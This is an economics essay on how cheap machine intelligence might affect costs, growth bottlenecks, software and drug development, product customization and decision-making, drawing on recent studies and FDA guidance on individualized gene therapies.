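The human brain gives a rough idea of how cheap thinking could become. A machine as efficient as the brain would use 20 watts. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $0.002 an hour, or about $17.50 for a year of continuous use. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman points out that millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. For $100, such a machine could run on electricity for 50,000 hours.

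An H100, which roughly matches the brain on Carlsmith's central estimate, uses 7 cents' worth of electricity an hour at its full 700 watts. If the chip costs $30,000 and runs constantly for four years, it adds 86 cents an hour, for a total of about 93 cents, or more than 450 times what the brain's energy would cost as electricity. Cooling, buildings and staff would add more. Making the chip as energy-efficient as a brain would save less than 7 cents an hour, so cheap thinking requires cheaper chips or software that needs fewer of them.

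If the brain does a hundred times as much computing as Carlsmith's central estimate, matching it would take a hundred H100s and cost about $93 an hour, barely less than Shulman's well-paid Americans earn.

The brain's electricity cost of $0.002 an hour is a guide to the price of general intelligence, but machines can do narrow tasks for less. If a specialist took twenty minutes over each GPQA Diamond question, she would answer three in an hour, and using Luna to answer three would cost about $0.0012. A pocket calculator does arithmetic for even less.

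Physics allows much greater efficiency than either the H100 or the brain achieves. An H100 uses more than 200 million times as much energy per operation as the minimum that Landauer's principle sets for erasing one bit. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain uses about seven million times that minimum. An operation may erase many bits, so the true gaps are smaller, but they are probably still very large. Before engineers reach the Landauer limit, they will probably be held back by the energy it takes to move data between memory and processor, and by the difficulty of removing heat from a small chip.

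### Cheap but not plentiful

Total spending on AI can rise while its price falls. If the price falls tenfold and customers buy thirty times as much, their spending triples. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Customers also give AI larger jobs. The French news report *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*, from Clubic, mentions a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the computing cost of a process run by AI agents could rise more than fivefold by 2028, even as models become more efficient.

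There may also be too few machines to meet demand. Shulman imagines adding ten million H100s a year. If each does as much thinking as a human brain, they would add only about 0.1% a year to the thinking already done by the world's eight billion people. Eight billion H100s would draw 5.6 trillion watts, more electricity than the world now generates. Eight billion machines as efficient as the brain would need only about 3% as much power, but someone would still have to build them. Factories for processors and memory chips take years to build, as do power stations and the lines that connect them to data centers.

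While chips are scarce, their rental price can stay far above their cost. Suppose an H100 could do work worth $100 an hour. If customers were bidding against each other, its owner would charge close to $100 rather than 93 cents until there were enough chips to do all the work worth that much. Shulman expects a scramble to make chips, which would be used for the most profitable thinking first. AGI could therefore remain expensive to hire for years even if it cost only cents an hour to run.

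The shortage would probably not last for centuries. Shulman estimates that capturing 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would provide about a million watts per person. For each person, that could run 50,000 machines as efficient as the brain, or about 1,400 H100s. There could be far more machine thinking than human thinking well before waste heat warmed the planet too much and further growth had to happen in space.

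### What token prices leave out

A customer also has to check the machine's work. Suppose a model drafts a report for 10 cents. An employee who earns $60 an hour spends fifteen minutes checking it, which costs $15. One draft in four needs another half hour of corrections, which adds $7.50 on average. The report costs $22.60 in all, and would still cost $22.50 if tokens became free.

That is much less than the $60 the company would pay if the employee took an hour to write the report herself. But to get the cost down to cents, the company would have to stop paying people to check the work. At $60 an hour, one minute of her time costs as much as 500 hours of electricity for a machine as efficient as the brain.

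Machines can do some of the checking. A program can test code or verify each step of a formal proof, and a second model can check a draft for mistakes. The second model helps less if both models learned from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes. Some errors take time to show up. Even if a machine's advice about where to build a factory costs little, a company may not know for years whether it was good.

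## When intelligence stops limiting output

Other inputs limit how much machine thinking can raise output, however cheap that thinking becomes. A construction company with a thousand free architects still needs concrete, a site and a permit. How much the architects help depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

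### A ceiling in numbers

Suppose an economy makes its output, *Y*, from intelligence, *I*, and everything else, *K*, which includes machines, energy, land and physical labor:

*Y* = (0.5*K*^*r* + 0.5*I*^*r*)^(1/*r*).

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*). At an elasticity of exactly 1, *r* is 0 and economists use the formula's limit, √(*KI*). The economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. The table shows what it produces if only intelligence increases.

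| Elasticity | 10 times the intelligence | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the inputs work like two stages of a job. Suppose a job takes half an hour of planning and half an hour of building. If planning becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 33 minutes instead of 60, so a worker can do 1.8 times as many jobs. Even if planning becomes instant, building still takes 30 minutes, so she can never do more than twice as many.

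At an elasticity of 2, intelligence can replace some of the other input. For example, an aircraft maker can run computer simulations instead of building models for a wind tunnel. Each extra unit of intelligence still adds less output than the one before, but output has no ceiling.

Even at an elasticity of 0.5, the economy can keep growing. With unlimited intelligence, output is 2*K*, so doubling everything else would double output. More thinking would raise output only if people or machines used it to increase *K* or get more out of it. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is about how far they could do that.

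The elasticity also affects the share of the economy's income that goes to intelligence. If each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, intelligence starts with half the income. After a tenfold increase in intelligence, its share falls to 9% at an elasticity of 0.5 but rises to 76% at an elasticity of 2. So an input can become plentiful and useful while people spend a shrinking share of their income on it.

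### Weak links

A real economy combines thousands of tasks. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over more and more tasks. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the ones that stay hard to automate limit the whole economy's growth. Growth could still explode in their model if machines did every task in both production and research.

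Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this idea. (Charles Jones also devised the Empty Planet model of a shrinking population.) They assume that a machine can completely replace a person at a given task, but that doing more of one task can't make up for doing too little of another. The tasks in short supply are "weak links". Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

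(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of the economy | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, roughly software's share | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third, roughly cognitive labor's share | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti favor an elasticity of 0.3, which means unlimited free cognitive labor would raise output by less than a fifth. But the bottom row shows that the gain depends heavily on the elasticity once machines do nearly everything.

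Their figure comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labor. One review of those studies found an average of 0.3, and some recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labor, because firms can also replace labor by giving machines new tasks. They also cite the history of computers. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of business income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as the two-input example predicts for an elasticity below 1. However, their data were released in 2024, before most of the boom in AI data centers.

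The 19% gain also leaves out any new work done by the people the machines replace. If they all moved into the remaining physical work and did it as well as the people already there, the gain would rise to 48%, assuming that capital provides another third of output and the amount of capital stays the same. Over a few decades, these workers could also build more of whatever was scarce.

To find out how quickly weak links disappear, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in American business and estimate what share of them firms had automated. It estimated about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the United States would have missed at least 87% of its productivity growth since then, even with machines still improving at their old tasks. This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgment. If the true pace of automation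 was half ChatGPT's estimate, their evidence that machines improve much faster than people almost disappears.

They then simulate a future in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income then becomes infinite before 2060, which means that the model stops applying.

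If such tasks exist, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Growth that slow would be hard to notice from year to year, but over a thousand years it would make the average person almost 150 times as rich.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only once machines have removed the vast majority of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links are the main reason economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026), replying to Jones in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Over a thousand years, the timing matters less than whether any essential task will always need a person.

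### Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

Weak links also exist within a single job. Michael Kremer described them in 1993 in a theory named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives everyday examples, such as a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who keeps time for most of a song.

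Suppose a product requires ten steps, and a worker gets each one right 90% of the time. All ten go right only 35% of the time. If a machine does five of the steps perfectly, the success rate rises to 59%. If it does nine, the rate rises to 90%, and the worker's one remaining step is the only one that can fail. Each step the machine takes over raises the success rate by more than the one before.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can spend the time they save on the tasks they still do. A consultant might spend two hours on each of five tasks, where the quality of each task is proportional to the time she spends on it and the quality of the whole is the product of all five. If machines match her work on four tasks, she can spend all ten hours on the fifth and make the whole result five times as good. Because automating one task changes the value of automating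 the others, a firm may need to automate several at once for automation to be worthwhile. For the same reason, Gans and Goldfarb think that measures that add up the automatable parts of a job will overstate how many workers machines displace.

Two other models also suggest that the last tasks in a group matter most. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, assumes that doing one task makes people better at related ones. People therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and automating the first few has little effect on output. Once machines can do the rest, people no longer need the practice, and output rises more. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies production in which AI can carry out several neighboring steps as one chain. If a person has to check each chain, for example, automating a step between two chains joins them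 and saves a check.

If these models are right, large gains could still follow a long period of disappointing ones, because automating nine steps out of ten may add little to output until a machine can also do the tenth.

### What more thinking cannot speed up

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where hiring more does little good once every plane has a pilot. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can do and suggests ways around some of them.

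| Limit | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the physical world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for earlier results | Laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals |
| Missing data | Physicists have too little data from particle accelerators to choose between theories | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow until prediction fails | Very little, if the system is truly chaotic |
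| Human rules and habits | The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change how they live | Better trials, or places that approve treatments faster |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei still expects large gains. He estimates that enough talented researchers could make the great discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. That delay seems to have come from a shortage of good ideas, not slow experiments.

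The economist Carl Benedikt Frey is more doubtful. In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, he disputes I. J. Good's prediction about the first ultraintelligent machine, partly because much useful knowledge exists only in what people do. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited Henry Ford's factories because blueprints didn't show how his workers organized production and solved problems on the shop floor. Other carmakers had similar trouble copying Toyota.

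An AI company could try to record everything workers do. Frey answers that people under surveillance may not share what they know, and that European privacy law would forbid much of the recording. These are serious obstacles for a company in Germany this decade, but they are weaker over centuries, when laws can change and firms in other countries can gain an advantage by recording more. Machines could also learn as Ford's workers did, by running a factory and correcting their mistakes, and would then need less of the knowledge that workers never wrote down.

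Cowen emphasizes how slowly people and institutions change. He estimates that the United States took forty years to distribute electricity in the best way. He expects powerful AI to spread faster, but thinks people who expect it to transform everything within a year or two are badly wrong. A forty-year delay would last most of a working life but only 4% of a thousand years.

Intelligence itself may be another limit. In September 2026 the economist Noah Smith discussed this idea on his blog, Noahpinion, to explain why such capable machines had changed daily life so little. The AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, since a nearly perfect ball can't get much rounder. The writer Clifford Sosin argues that a better reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but can't produce new facts without contact with the world.

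Smith doesn't think this rules out large gains, because a country can have more minds without having smarter ones. A thousand copies of an engineer no cleverer than the best human ones could work on a thousand problems at once. In the production function, *I* includes the number of minds as well as their ability, so a limit on ability doesn't stop *I* from growing.

### How a bottleneck could move

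Amodei expects other inputs to limit what intelligence can produce at first, but less so over time as intelligence is increasingly used to work around them. Suppose developing a drug takes two years of design and eight of trials, and one candidate in ten works. Making design instant saves only two of the ten years. But if better design also means that half the candidates work, the same trials produce five times as many drugs. In the two-input example, that would be like making the trials in *K* more productive, which raises the ceiling on output.

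People could get more out of other scarce inputs in similar ways. Better designs could use less steel, and better scheduling could keep an expensive machine running. Robots would let machine intelligence do physical work too, and factories that could build more factories would make *K* much easier to increase.

Another of Smith's examples is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter tall. He says nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, because it consists of many small tricks that different employees use. But if a manufacturer put sensors throughout a plant, AI could suggest small changes, measure the results and keep what worked. This would speed up learning on the factory floor, though testing each change would still take as long as the process takes to run.

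Smith also speculates that some complicated systems follow patterns that machines could use even though no person could write them down as laws. Language seems to be one such system, since engineers built fluent models without a theory of it, and Smith wonders whether turbulence or the economy might be others. Using these patterns would overcome some limits people now blame on complexity, but it wouldn't help with true chaos, where predictions fail because nobody can measure the present precisely enough.

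Removing one bottleneck often exposes another. *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (Kirgis, 2026) applies Herbert Simon's observation that a wealth of information makes attention scarce. If machines can design a thousand useful medicines a week, laboratories may run short of patients for trials. If laboratories find enough patients, factories may run short of ingredients. Output can still rise a great deal along the way, because each new shortage limits output only after it has passed the previous limit.

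Some bottlenecks might never disappear. A law could require a human judge, and customers might insist on a human nurse. But people could drop such requirements if keeping them meant giving up too much, as they could the human rules in Amodei's table, but not physical laws. A lasting requirement would restrict output more if other production depended on the human work. A rule that only humans may play professional football would hold back football but not steel, while a rule that a human must approve every change to every factory could hold back almost everything. Pascual Restrepo similarly distinguishes bottleneck work from accessory work in his model of an AGI economy.

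### What happened when code became cheap

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks today, because AI already writes a lot of code and the later stages of development leave detailed records. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. He measured productivity by how many pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) each engineer merged.

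He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 of their pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote about 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this rise AI caused, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Only about 12% came immediately, and the rest built up as developers used the tools more.

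The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compare each new user only with people who had not yet started give increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Those methods may understate an effect that grows with use. But the company had unusually favorable conditions, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant.

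Human code review did not keep up. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These figures show that a shortage of human attention can limit output even when code is cheap, and that a company can get round the shortage by letting machines do more of the checking. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers had to undo, but they had no direct measure of defects or of how easy the code was to maintain, and they couldn't tell how much the extra code was worth. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month between July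 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed software further toward its users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, since many apparent nonusers in the same week might have been using AI privately. After adopting every generation of tools up to the newest agents, developers produced:

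- 17.3 times as many lines of code
- 2.8 times as many commits, which are recorded sets of changes
- 2.5 times as many pull requests
- 1.5 times as many projects worked on
- 1.3 times as many releases of finished software

Demirer and colleagues infer an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage. An elasticity that low would limit the gain from unlimited intelligence to 26% in the two-input example.

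The drop from 17.3 to 1.3 probably exaggerates the bottleneck, because AI often writes more lines than a job needs, and one release can contain more improvements than it used to. Still, releases increased much less than commits did, so human work at the later stages seems to have limited output.

Finished software also has to find users. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose overall, sharply in two of the stores but little on SourceForge. But the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share failed to attract even a modest audience. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or people may have been slow to discover good ones. The study measures quality only indirectly and leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could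 account for much of the benefit.

These studies also cover a time when people still had to do important parts of the work. If AGI could review code, test it with users and decide what to build next, the later stages would depend less on human effort. The low elasticity is evidence about what limits today's AI, and it could change as machines improve. But even if machines did all of this work, that would not give people more time to use the apps.

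### Productivity in the whole economy

Gains of this kind have been hard to see in national statistics. Smith described recent productivity growth as fairly robust but "nothing really amazing", and he saw no significant disruption to employment. He thinks AGI has already arrived, and reports that many people he knows are surprised at how little has changed. Others would say that the machines of 2026 still lack some human abilities. If so, modest growth is weaker evidence of what AGI would do.

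Some studies also predict modest gains over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and arrived at 0.7 points. After ten years at these rates, AI would have raised productivity by about 1% on Acemoglu's estimate and 7% on theirs.

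We would expect a slow start if firms have to reorganize before they benefit. He and colleagues compare AI with the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only when the companies also changed how people worked and taught them new skills. But we would also expect a slow start if some bottleneck will always remain. In the simulation by Jones and Tonetti that continues past trends, an economy that eventually automates every task and one that never automates the last few grow at almost the same rate for 75 years. So we can't tell from today's productivity figures which kind of economy we live in.

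## Products designed for one user

Most companies sell the same product to many people because the fixed cost of design, the cost of working out how to make something, is the same whether they sell one or a million. The number of buyers a product needs to break even is

buyers needed = fixed cost ÷ margin per unit,

where the margin is the price minus the cost of making one more unit. With a $10 margin, a fixed cost of $100,000 needs 10,000 buyers, and a fixed cost of $1,000 needs 100. If cheap intelligence brought the fixed cost down to $10, one buyer would be enough.

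But design is rarely the only fixed cost. Suppose $50,000 of the $100,000 pays for design and the other $50,000 for testing and approval. If design becomes free, the company still needs 5,000 buyers, or one buyer willing to pay $50,000 more than the product costs to make.

### What buyers gain from a closer fit

Without fixed costs or other economies of scale, companies could make every conceivable variety in tiny amounts, as Neary (2012) notes in the lectures *Monopolistic Competition*. Dixit and Stiglitz (1977) built the standard model of how fixed costs affect variety in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*. Making fewer kinds of product saves on fixed costs but gives buyers less choice.

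In the model, each product has a fixed cost *a* and costs *c* per unit to make. The elasticity of substitution between any two products is σ, which must be above 1. New companies enter the market until the last one only just breaks even. Each then sells

(σ − 1)*a* / *c*

units. This is the break-even rule again, with competition setting the margin at *c*/(σ − 1). The more easily buyers can replace one product with another, the thinner the margin.

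If the fixed cost falls tenfold and buyers spend the same total, there will be ten times as many products, each selling a tenth as much. The total quantity doesn't change, but buyers get more out of it. Multiplying the number of products by *v* multiplies buyers' benefit by *v*^(1/(σ − 1)).

| Elasticity between products | Benefit with 10 times as many products | With 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
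| 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

These gains have no ceiling because the model treats every new product as equally different from all the others. Dixit and Stiglitz call this assumption restrictive, and it suits restaurants better than shoes. Suppose people's feet vary in length over a range of 10 centimeters and only length affects fit. With ten evenly spaced sizes, the average shoe is 2.5 millimeters too long or too short. With a hundred sizes, the average error is 0.25 millimeters, so a shoemaker who measured every foot could improve the average fit by only 0.25 millimeters.

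Dixit and Stiglitz also found that, when σ is constant, the market offers fewer products than would be best for buyers. A product is worth making if its total value to buyers exceeds its total cost, but a company that charges everyone the same price can't collect all of that value. Some worthwhile products therefore never break even, and cheaper design would let companies sell some of them.

### Software for one person or firm

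Cheap intelligence should affect software most, because almost all of software's fixed cost is the thinking needed to decide what a program should do, write it and test it. An extra copy costs almost nothing. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, writes in Freethink that he expects people will be able to afford custom programs that were once too expensive. He also expects new businesses in markets too small to support a human team.

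It is hard to tell how much of this has happened. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had small audiences, which may be partly because developers are writing for narrower groups, and not only because more of the apps are bad. Their study also leaves out private programs, which matter most here.

Maintaining a custom program could also cost more than writing it. Suppose an AI system writes a booking program for a bicycle repair shop for $20. Tax rules, phones and payment services keep changing, so the shop pays a programmer $60 an hour for five hours of updates each year, or $300. A company that sells one program to 10,000 shops could spread that $300 over all of them, at 3 cents a shop.

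AGI could also maintain the program, since that is much the same work as writing it. But someone has to notice when there is an error. If a popular program miscalculates sales tax, one of its 10,000 users will probably complain within days. The owner of the only copy of a program might not find out until the tax office writes to her, and she may have no seller to hold responsible. Automated tests would help if they covered the mistake.

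### Teaching

A school class also spreads a cost over many users. If a teacher costs $50 an hour, each pupil in a class of 25 pays $2, while a pupil with a private tutor pays the full $50. A machine tutor that costs less than $2 an hour would make an individual lesson cheaper than a place in a class.

Planning lessons, explaining ideas and marking work are mostly thinking. But schools also pay for rooms and for adults to look after children. Learning also takes the pupil's own time and effort, so a tutor that does too much of the work can leave the pupil worse off.

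Freethink cites Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who reports that students who used ChatGPT for homework without guidance often let it do the work for them. They learned less and scored lower on exams. Studies in classrooms from Harvard to Nigeria found that AI could greatly improve learning when teachers guided its use and the prompts followed sound teaching methods. These results support using AI in teaching, but they don't show that it can replace teachers, since their guidance was part of what worked.

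Schools would still have a reason to teach similar material, because universities and employers use common exams to compare applicants. A machine tutor could teach one pupil algebra through music and another through football, but both would have to solve the same equations in the exam.

### A treatment for one infant

Developers of gene therapies have usually chosen common disorders because more patients mean more sales to cover the cost of development, according to PBS's *Experimental gene editing helped a desperately ill baby thrive*. For example, the first gene-editing therapy approved in the United States treats sickle cell disease, which affects millions of people.

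In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated an infant with a therapy designed only for him. KJ Muldoon, born in August 2024, had a mutation that kept his liver from making the normal form of CPS1, an enzyme that helps remove ammonia from the blood. Ammonia can damage the brain. About one baby in a million has the condition, and many die before they can get a liver transplant. Dozens of researchers took six months to produce a base editor, a tool that finds and changes one wrong letter of DNA, according to Scientific American's *Gene Editing Helped One Baby*. After KJ received it in February, his ammonia levels fell and he needed less medication. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, a 2026 review, warns that this is one patient with a short follow-up, and that nobody should call it a cure.

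Kiran Musunuru, one of KJ's doctors, told PBS that the treatment cost about as much as a liver transplant and related care, which is more than $800,000. Cheaper intelligence would reduce the cost of design, but the team also had to manufacture the editor, test its safety and care for a very sick child.

Musunuru's team hopes to save time mainly by reusing what it has already made. In October 2025 it described a trial for at least five more children, with mutations in any of seven genes. The researchers plan to keep every component of KJ's treatment except the guide RNA, which directs the editor to the right letter. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, has indicated that it will accept some of the safety data from KJ's treatment. Musunuru expects each new therapy to take three or four months.

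Reusing tests can let a company break even with only one buyer per variant of a product. In the earlier example, testing cost $50,000 and each sale had a $10 margin, so the company needed 5,000 buyers. If 5,000 variants can all rely on the same tests, it still needs 5,000 buyers, but each can buy a different variant.

### What regulators have done since

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a draft published in February, describes how developers could show that an individualized therapy works when only a few patients can provide evidence. The draft doesn't create a new route to approval or relax the legal standards, as the law firm McDermott points out in *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*.

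A second draft, from October 27, would let one license cover many variants of a gene-editing treatment. The law firm Akin describes its terms in *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development, Issues Draft Guidance* (2026). The developer would use clinical data to propose limits on how much the editing components may vary and laboratory tests each variant must pass. After approval, the developer could usually add a variant within those limits on laboratory evidence alone. If the laboratory results didn't reliably predict safety and effectiveness in patients, the FDA would still expect clinical data.

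Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's biologics center, had argued for something like this in 2024. The human genome has about three billion letters, and BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* quotes him joking, "I don't think we can have three billion visits to the FDA a year". Beam Therapeutics, one company that might benefit, is already testing a treatment for several of the mutations that cause phenylketonuria, another inherited disorder.

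Both drafts are nonbinding, and the October one covers only diseases caused by a known mutation in a single gene. Variants of a base editor are unusually similar, so much of the evidence about one applies to the next. A new drug for depression may have little in common with the last one, so its developer can't reuse as much evidence.

Even gene editing would still have other costs. A new guide RNA might direct the editor to the wrong part of the genome, so developers have to look for unintended edits. The FDA issued a separate draft on how to do that, which it announced in *Guidance supports framework for accelerating development of individualized therapies*. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's proposed plausible mechanism framework presents CMC challenges* reports that the agency's efforts to ease manufacturing requirements for gene therapies don't extend to individualized ones.

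Someone also has to pay for these treatments. Scientific American reports that Musunuru's team would need a company to sponsor an application for approval. The Scientist's *FDA proposes speedy plausible mechanism framework for rare disease drug development* quotes a specialist who thinks the work needs incentives to attract industry money. The federal agency that runs Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, plans to negotiate prices for more gene therapies for the states, according to BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals*. That could help families get treatments, but it wouldn't make the treatments cheap to produce.

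### Buildings and manufactured goods

Crawford imagines someone who wants a corkscrew that is also a lemon zester. Crawford forecasts that an AI system would produce the design files and an automated factory would make a prototype. For most physical goods, however, the cost of design matters less than the cost of making only one.

Suppose a mold for a plastic handle costs $20,000 and each molded handle then costs $1. A 3D printer needs no mold, but each handle costs $11. Printing is cheaper for fewer than 2,000 handles. A company that molds 100,000 identical handles pays $1.20 each, including the mold. A buyer who wants her own design pays $11, about nine times as much, even if the design is free.

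Flexible manufacturing, which uses machines that can switch designs without new tooling, could narrow the gap. Cheap intelligence could help by programming the machines and planning their work. If the cost of a printed handle fell to $2, including plastic and machine time, a personal design would cost only 80 cents more than the standard one.

Safety tests are harder to avoid. A corkscrew needs few, but crash-testing a child's car seat destroys it, so the maker of a one-off seat would have to build at least two. Simulations could replace some of these tests if regulators came to trust them. As with gene editors, regulators would probably trust simulations sooner for small changes to a familiar design.

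Architects already design many buildings for one client and one site, so cheap intelligence would change buildings less than other products. If a house costs $400,000 to build, including $30,000 for design, free design saves 7.5%. Most of the rest goes to materials, labor and inspections. Repeating the same plan also saves money, because the crew gets faster and the builder can order the same windows in bulk. The client might gain more from a better design than from a cheaper one, since a machine could try a thousand layouts and find one that needs less heating.

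### Why people might still choose standard products

Some products are useful partly because other people have the same ones. A mechanic can replace a standard bolt, and a new employee already knows how to use a common spreadsheet. Crawford suggests that people could create a version of Sherlock Holmes set in medieval Japan. If everyone watched a different version, they would have nobody to discuss it with.

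Cheap intelligence could solve the practical problems of products designed for one user, for example by translating between file formats or writing a manual for a machine that only one factory owns. Often only the parts that connect to other things need to be standard, such as the plug on a unique lamp.

Buyers may also not know what they want. Someone buying a standard chair can sit in it first and read what other owners think. She can do neither with a chair designed for her, because it doesn't exist yet. A design system could ask her questions, and in principle twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to choose among about a million designs. At fifteen seconds each, that takes five minutes. If her time is worth $60 an hour, answering costs her $5, half the margin in the break-even example, and she may still be wrong about how firm a seat she likes.

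A system could learn more by watching how she uses the product. This works well for software, because the system can remove a button she never presses and put it back the next day if she complains. But rebuilding a chair wastes wood and fabric, so an adjustable office chair may suit her better than one made to measure. She can change its height after a week of use.

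## Whether decisions would become more rational

A buyer who answers twenty questions about a chair spends time to decide better. Economists call this benefit the value of information, which is how much better she can expect a decision to turn out because someone learned or worked something out first.

Suppose a household is choosing between two insurance plans with the same cover, one of which will end up costing $100 more. If it guesses, it picks the worse plan half the time and loses $50 on average. Analysis that cut the chance of a mistake from 50% to 10% would reduce the average loss to $10, so it would be worth $40. The household would lose money by paying an expert $200 for an hour of analysis, but would come out ahead by paying 50 cents to run an AI model.

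The table shows how large the average loss must be before analysis that removes 80% of it pays for itself, with the user's time valued at $60 an hour.

| Analysis | Cost | Average loss at which it starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| An hour with an expert | $200 | $250 |
| An AI model, plus three minutes to read the answer | $3.50 | $4.38 |
| An AI model whose answer nobody reads | $0.50 | $0.63 |

As the price of a model run falls, people can use models for smaller decisions, but they gain less from each one. If a run cost 5 cents instead of 50, it would become worth using on choices with an average loss just under 63 cents. Someone who made a thousand of these choices a year would save at most about $450, and only if she let the model choose for her. If she spent three minutes reading each answer, her time would be worth more than the savings, even if the model were free.

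Analysis is also worth nothing if it can't change what people do. A household gains nothing from a perfect comparison of plans if it would keep its current one whatever the result. Good AI advice therefore helps only if people act on the right parts of it.

### Trials of AI advice

Many people already ask chatbots about personal decisions. Among 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% did so at least a few times a week, and only 12% never did. The sample is too small to represent the public, but it suggests that the habit is common among people who use chatbots.

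An early field experiment found that such advice could do harm. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small business owners in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen half WhatsApp access to GPT-4, prompted to act as a Kenyan business adviser (described in their article *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The published version of the paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues or profits. But the adviser made results nearly 10% worse for owners who had been doing badly, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

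The two groups differed in which advice they followed, though they seemed to ask similar questions and get similar advice. The analysis was almost free, but the owners still had to judge which suggestions suited their business, and some judged badly. GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, and a better adviser should make fewer bad suggestions. But it might still fail to distinguish a café that a discount would fill from one where it would only shrink profits.

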